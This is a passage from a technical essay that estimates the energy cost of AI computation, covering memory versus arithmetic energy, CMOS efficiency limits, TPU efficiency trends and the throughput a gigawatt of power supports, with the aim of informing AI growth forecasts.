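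A spiking network can still use less energy than a non-spiking one when spikes are rare, the time steps are few and the chip needs little energy to send a spike. Yan and colleagues assumed that sending a spike takes 12 times as much energy per bit as sending data in bulk, and found that spiking used less energy in only one of 12 versions of an image classifier. With a ratio of four instead of 12, spiking used less energy in 11 versions, and with a ratio of one, in all 12. It also used less energy in seven of the 12 when each active unit sent exactly one spike and encoded its value in the spike's timing. Encoding values this way may reduce accuracy, though. When Shen and colleagues encoded input images by spike timing, the accuracy of three spiking transformers fell from about 95% to between 82% and 84%.

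In *SparrowSNN*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2024) calculated a similar limit for small medical sensors, using energies for a 22 nm chip. Counting only arithmetic, a spiking network uses less energy than a conventional one if each input sends no more than 2.6 spikes on average. Including memory lowers the limit to 1.7. In their test on heart signals, staying within the limit reduced accuracy by about 12%. Their own chip avoids this trade-off by adding up each input's spikes before using each weight once, which is close to what a quantized conventional network does.

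### A worked example

Suppose Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, is generating one token in FP8 after about 16,000 tokens of earlier text. Manohararajah and Thangarasa published counts and GPU measurements for this case in November 2026. They work for Exstill, which is designing a chip to compete with GPUs on small models, so they have an interest in making GPUs look wasteful. Their figures for Exstill's chip are simulated because the chip has not been manufactured yet.

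The model uses 1.72 billion weights per token, each in one MAC. Attention, the part of the model that relates the new token to the earlier ones, adds 1.88 billion MACs (2 × 28 layers × 16 heads × 128 numbers × 16,384 tokens). Exstill's simulated figure for a 5 nm circuit is 246 fJ per MAC, so the total of 3.60 billion MACs uses 0.89 mJ.

At one byte per weight, the model's weights take up 1.72 GB, and reading them from HBM4 at 24.4 pJ per byte would take 42 mJ. The actual traffic is about 2 GB, probably because the published model stores some weights in 16 bits, so the energy rises to 49 mJ.

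The GPU also has to read the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values the model computed for earlier tokens. Each token takes up 112 KiB (2 × 28 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes), so the whole cache is 1.88 GB, and reading it takes 46 mJ. The GPU can read the weights once for several users, but it has to read a separate cache for each user.

| Energy per token (mJ) | One user | Sixteen users |
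|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reading weights | 49 | 3 |
| Reading the key-value cache | 46 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 96 | 50 |
| Measured on one NVIDIA B300 | 994 | 347 |

The estimate covers only 10% of the measured energy for one user and 14% for sixteen. The gap is partly because the memory figure is too low. The B300 uses the older HBM3E, and moving data across the processor takes additional energy. At the 105 pJ per byte that Karfakis and colleagues use for the A100, the estimated totals rise to about 410 mJ for one user and 210 mJ for sixteen.

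Most of the rest comes from how long each token takes. With one user, the B300 drew 461 W for 2.15 ms per token, which is 0.99 J. Reading 3.9 GB at its rated 8 terabytes a second takes only 0.5 ms. For the other 1.7 ms, the GPU drew power while mostly doing something else. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of this delay to software and scheduling, because the GPU has to start a long chain of small operations for every token. They didn't profile the software, but infer this from the delay, which stays the same however many users share the GPU. They estimate that hand-tuned software would roughly halve their chip's advantage over the B300.

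If we start with the A100's memory energy and add a constant 300 W for as long as each token takes, the estimate is within 6% of all six of Exstill's measurements, from one user to sixteen. This supports the explanation, though the 300 W was chosen to fit the measurements. It covers both static power and whatever the software keeps busy, and it would have to be higher if the B300 uses less energy per byte than the A100, which it may. This background power accounts for about 650 mJ per token with one user, and about 120 mJ per token with sixteen, because they share the same delay.

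### Independent measurements

By Exstill's figures, a B300 serving one user uses 1,120 times the energy of the arithmetic, but a small model with few users and long conversations is close to the worst case for a GPU. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 AI models on NVIDIA's H100 and B200. Qwen 3 32B, which has about 19 times as many parameters as Exstill's example, used 151 mJ per token on one B200 with a batch size of 512. That is less than half of what the small model used with sixteen users. At the A100's 1.4 pJ per MAC, arithmetic would account for about 45 mJ of the 151 mJ, or 30%. Arithmetic's share of the energy can therefore range from under 0.1% to about a third, depending on how the operator runs the model.

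Long answers reduce the benefit of batching. When the same 32-billion-parameter model worked through problems step by step, its key-value caches filled the memory, and the largest possible batch fell from 512 to 128. Energy per token doubled to 312 mJ. The answers were also 11 times longer, so each one took 2,192 J, compared with 95 J in ordinary conversation.

An estimate should also be labeled as per token or per request, since one can fall while the other rises. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), based on measurements of the H100 and H200, reports that longer answers can lower the energy per token by spreading fixed energy use over more tokens, even though the whole request uses more energy.

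Changing the number format can also save less energy than the table implies. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers should reduce arithmetic energy severalfold and halve the energy of reading weights. But at batch sizes of 8 to 16, Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit format FP8 used 13% to 56% more energy than 16-bit numbers in all seven comparisons, partly because the GPU had to perform extra operations to convert between formats. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, FP8 used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a median saving of 11%.

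## How to use the figures in a forecast

A forecast of AI's growth may depend on how much energy an operation uses now, how much it could use at the physical limit of present chip technology, or how much AI capability a given power supply can support. Horowitz's table gives only the first. Readers can easily mistake it for evidence of the other two, usually by treating the large ratio between the energy of a DRAM access and that of a multiplication as a limit on progress.

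At least three works on the future of AI computing use the table, but they rely on it to very different degrees. Hennessy showed the 7 nm version right after a chart of AI training costs from the research group Epoch AI. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, the 2023 paper by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, cites Horowitz's keynote only as background, for the energy of a DRAM access. Lee and Bruck base their whole argument on the table.

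### The physical limit of present chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu asked how many operations per joule a chip could perform if engineers optimized it fully but still used CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all current processors. They considered 4-bit numbers and a chip at about room temperature.

The paper starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J (the paper gives 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the ln 2). A transistor working at that energy would make constant errors, so the paper allows 10 to 100 times more for reliability and widens the range a little to fit earlier estimates.

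They then estimated how many transistors switch per operation. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch, so the minimum is 30. For the maximum of 3,000, they assumed ten times as many transistors, to include control and other overhead, with nearly all of them switching.

For wires, the energy per operation is C × L × N × V², where C is the capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires and V the voltage. The usual factor of ½ is absent if the chip both charges and discharges each wire.

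| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The worst-case capacitance is today's value, which has hardly changed since 2007. The wire lengths are five times the spacing between transistor gates. That spacing is 48 nm on a 3 nm chip, and the industry's roadmap projects that it will fall only to 38 nm by 2037. The worst case uses 38 nm, and the best case assumes 2.5 nm.

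If only switching used energy, the limit would be between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. If only wires used energy, the ranges above would put the limit between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The paper gives 1.5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ for wires, but the second number looks like a mistake because a later passage uses 10¹⁹.

Leakage turned out not to matter much. A chip with 80 billion of the older flat transistors would have leaked about 520 W, but Ho and colleagues calculated about 0.01 W for the fin-shaped transistors that replaced them. Leakage is comparable to the other two terms only at their most optimistic values, so the final model omits it.

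"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" combines the terms by drawing random values from every range, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and allowing for unknown correlations between them. The geometric mean is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 fJ each, and one standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction. Because a multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of its width, the paper divides by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. NVIDIA's H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule at its rated peak. The paper concludes that there is a 50% chance that efficiency gains will end before chips are 207 times as efficient as the H100.

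At the middle of every range, switching and wires use almost the same energy, about 0.05 fJ each. But if the roadmap is right, wires set the limit. At 0.6 V, with 190 nm wires, today's capacitance and 300 wires per operation, the wires alone use 4.1 fJ. That leaves room for an 11-fold improvement on the H100, so most of the 207-fold gain depends on engineers beating the roadmap on voltage and wire length.

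The estimate excludes reversible computing, which would recover much of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat each time they switch. It also excludes analog and optical designs, and chips that compute inside their memory. For forecasting AI, I think the omission of external memory matters more, since the model includes only the wires of the arithmetic unit. Reading one 4-bit number from HBM4 takes about 12 pJ, as much energy as 57,000 operations at the limit. A chip could therefore reach the limit and still be hardly more energy-efficient on a workload that reuses little data.

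### How fast chips are improving

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares five generations of Google's AI chips. The efficiency column below is rated peak performance divided by rated power, so it doesn't measure efficiency on real workloads. The last column is peak 16-bit performance divided by memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Year | Peak performance per watt (TPU v2 = 1) | Peak 16-bit operations per byte of HBM bandwidth |
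|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 1 | 66 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1.8 | 137 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4.9 | 229 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 5.2 | 166 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 29.3 | 316 |

The gain averaged about 1.5-fold a year over eight years, but it was very uneven. TPU v5p was only 6% better than its predecessor, while Ironwood was 5.6 times better than v5p. A factor of two in that last gain came from the number format, because Ironwood runs FP8 twice as fast as 16-bit numbers and v5p gains nothing from 8-bit formats. In 16-bit numbers, Ironwood was 2.8 times better. Even if NVIDIA's chips had improved as much since the H100, they would still be more than 70-fold short of the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated.

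Measurements from Google's data centers support a gain of this size. Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, reported that Ironwood machines caused 3.7 times less carbon per operation than v5p machines in January 2026. They applied the same carbon intensity of electricity to both, so most of the reduction came from using less energy per operation. They partly credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. That explanation doesn't fit, because such models save energy by needing fewer operations, which doesn't in itself reduce the energy per operation.

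Efficiency can also improve on hardware that hasn't changed. Carbon per operation on the older TPU v5e fell by 43% in 15 months, which Huang and Patterson attribute to a 72% rise in average utilization.

### Will data movement cap AI?

Lee and Bruck warn that AI's growth "may be capped not by algorithms but by physics". They put the ratio of movement energy to compute energy at 992 for a 7 nm chip with DDR5, and suggest it may reach 3,000 by 2030. Processors would then need their data within 1.6 cm. Lee works for the memory maker SK Hynix, which has developed memory with built-in processing, the kind of remedy Lee and Bruck favor.

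The formulas define the ratio for one bit moved one metre, while the figure of 992 is for 64 bits moved one centimetre. Converting it means dividing by 64 and scaling up from a centimetre to a metre. The scaling depends on how energy grows with distance, which the formulas allow to be any power between 1 and 3. The converted ratio is 1,550 with a power of 1 and 155,000 with a power of 2, so a forecast of 3,000 has no definite meaning in these formulas.

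Distance may not be the main problem, because much of the energy of a DRAM access must go to something other than sending data along the wire. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, a post discussed below, pointed out that 10-gigabit Ethernet uses 2 to 5 W at each end of a 100-metre copper cable. That is 2 to 5 pJ per bit per metre, whereas a DDR access at 20 pJ per bit over a centimetre uses 2,000 pJ per bit per metre.

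The ratio can also rise while total energy use falls. If a DDR access stays at 1,300 pJ, the ratio reaches 3,000 when an FP32 multiplication falls to 0.43 pJ, a third of its 7 nm value. The same workload would then use less energy in total, because arithmetic would take less energy and moving data would take the same amount as before. However, a high ratio does limit how much further improvements in arithmetic can help.

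The biggest gap in Lee and Bruck's argument is that it leaves out data reuse. Both their ratio and their proof that placing computation beside data saves energy assume that every operation has to move its data. But even at a ratio of 3,000, fetching and arithmetic take equal energy once the chip uses each of the two FP32 numbers in a 64-bit access 1,500 times. Training and prompt processing can reach that level.

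An older debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across the board, shows how much reuse can change a forecast. In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Cannell (2022) argued that the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. If so, AGI would arrive near the end of chip progress, and hardware improvements could do little to speed up a rapid takeoff. The post doesn't cite the 2014 table (its only reference to Horowitz is a 1997 paper on voltage), but makes a similar point about data movement. Cannell estimated that a GPU system reading the 10¹⁵ bits of a brain-sized network over 3 cm of wire, 100 times a second, would need 300 kW, compared with about 10 W for the brain.

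That works out at 3 pJ per bit, about the same as HBM4. Yet Cannell forecast about 1 kW per AGI, because 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of the same network together and share each fetch of a weight. Other readers replied that $2,000 a year for power and cooling would be trivial for an AGI. Cannell agreed that energy probably wouldn't be a tight economic constraint on early systems, but still expected the world's power supply to limit a fast takeoff.

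Lee and Bruck's argument is much stronger when a model generates text one token at a time. Ma and Patterson describe this kind of generation as inherently memory bound, and expect long reasoning and long contexts to make it more so. Hardware trends have made the problem worse. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit performance of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. In the TPU table, Ironwood likewise needs almost five times as many operations per byte as TPU v2 did to keep its arithmetic units busy. Batching eases the problem for the weights but not for the key-value caches.

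Ma and Patterson discuss several remedies:

- **Computing on the base die of an HBM stack.** This keeps HBM's bandwidth but uses 2 to 3 times less power, because the data travels a shorter path.
- **Custom 3D stacks of memory and logic.** A wider connection could improve bandwidth per watt further. Cooling is harder because a stack has less surface area, though text generation needs little arithmetic, so the logic can run slowly and at low voltage.
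- **Computing inside the memory chips.** This offers 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but software has to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact. Ma and Patterson think this is too hard for large models in data centers.
- **High-bandwidth flash.** Stacked flash chips would hold ten times as much data as HBM. By their rough figures it could use up to twice HBM4's power at the same bandwidth, so it helps to fit a large model on fewer chips but doesn't make each byte cheaper to read.

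I would put an efficiency gain of 2 or 3 times into a forecast and be wary of anything larger. UPMEM, which makes memory with built-in processors, reported a 20-fold gain in power efficiency. Lee and Bruck acknowledge that an outside evaluation of real UPMEM hardware found energy savings of 11% to 20% on some database operations and a 58% increase on others.

There's also some evidence that memory isn't yet limiting overall growth. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Although the index measures capacity, not energy, one would expect it to grow more slowly than 8-bit computing capacity if memory were the bottleneck.

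### What a gigawatt buys

The reuse formula gives the number of MACs per second if an operator could use 1 GW entirely for FP8 MACs, at 246 fJ each, and for reading their inputs from HBM4, at 24.4 pJ per byte. The last two columns show what happens if memory energy falls to a third, or if arithmetic reaches the limit estimated by Ho and colleagues.

| Reuse | Memory's share of energy | MACs per second (10²¹) | With a third of the memory energy | With arithmetic at the limit |
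|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.0406 | 0.119 | 0.0410 |
| 100 | 50% | 2.04 | 3.05 | 4.07 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4.03 | 4.05 | 241 |

A gigawatt powers about 100 times as many operations at a reuse of 10,000 as at a reuse of 1. Raising reuse from 1 to 100 multiplies the number of operations by 50, but raising it from 100 to 10,000 only doubles it.

For the last column, I scaled the 4-bit limit to 8 bits by the paper's square rule and counted a MAC as two operations, which gives 1.7 fJ, or 1/145 of today's figure. This reduction raises output by only 1% at a reuse of 1, but doubles it at 100 and multiplies it by 60 at 10,000. Reducing the energy used by memory instead raises output most when reuse is low. A forecaster therefore has to determine the level of reuse before judging whether better arithmetic or better memory matters more.

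All these numbers are upper limits. In the Qwen3-1.7B example, an estimate of this kind covered only 10% to 14% of the measured energy. Measurements of energy per task are a safer starting point where they exist. The 32-billion-parameter model that Chung and colleagues tested used 95 J for an ordinary answer and 2,192 J for one with step-by-step reasoning. At those rates, 1 GW of processor power would produce about 10 million ordinary answers a second, or 460,000 reasoned ones. Which of these represents more capability depends on the value of the answers, which energy figures don't measure.

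The energy needed for a given task can also change much faster than the energy per operation. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, six times faster than the cost of compute. The estimate is based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, for which *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter.

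The TPUs' gain of 1.5-fold a year in performance per watt can explain only a small part of a 13-fold fall in price. The rest must come from other changes, such as models that need fewer operations for the same score, cheaper hardware or lower profit margins. Horowitz's table doesn't cover any of these.

The 13-fold yearly fall in price per task doesn't show that energy per task is falling as fast, because electricity is a small part of the price. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years would take about $3,000 of electricity, when the chip itself sold for $30,000. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a 1 GW data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. A shortage of power can still limit growth, though. Jouppi and colleagues write that chip designers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar, because new data centers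 struggle to get enough electricity. A forecast for a fixed power supply therefore needs its own estimate of how fast energy per task is falling, preferably from repeated measurements of the same task.
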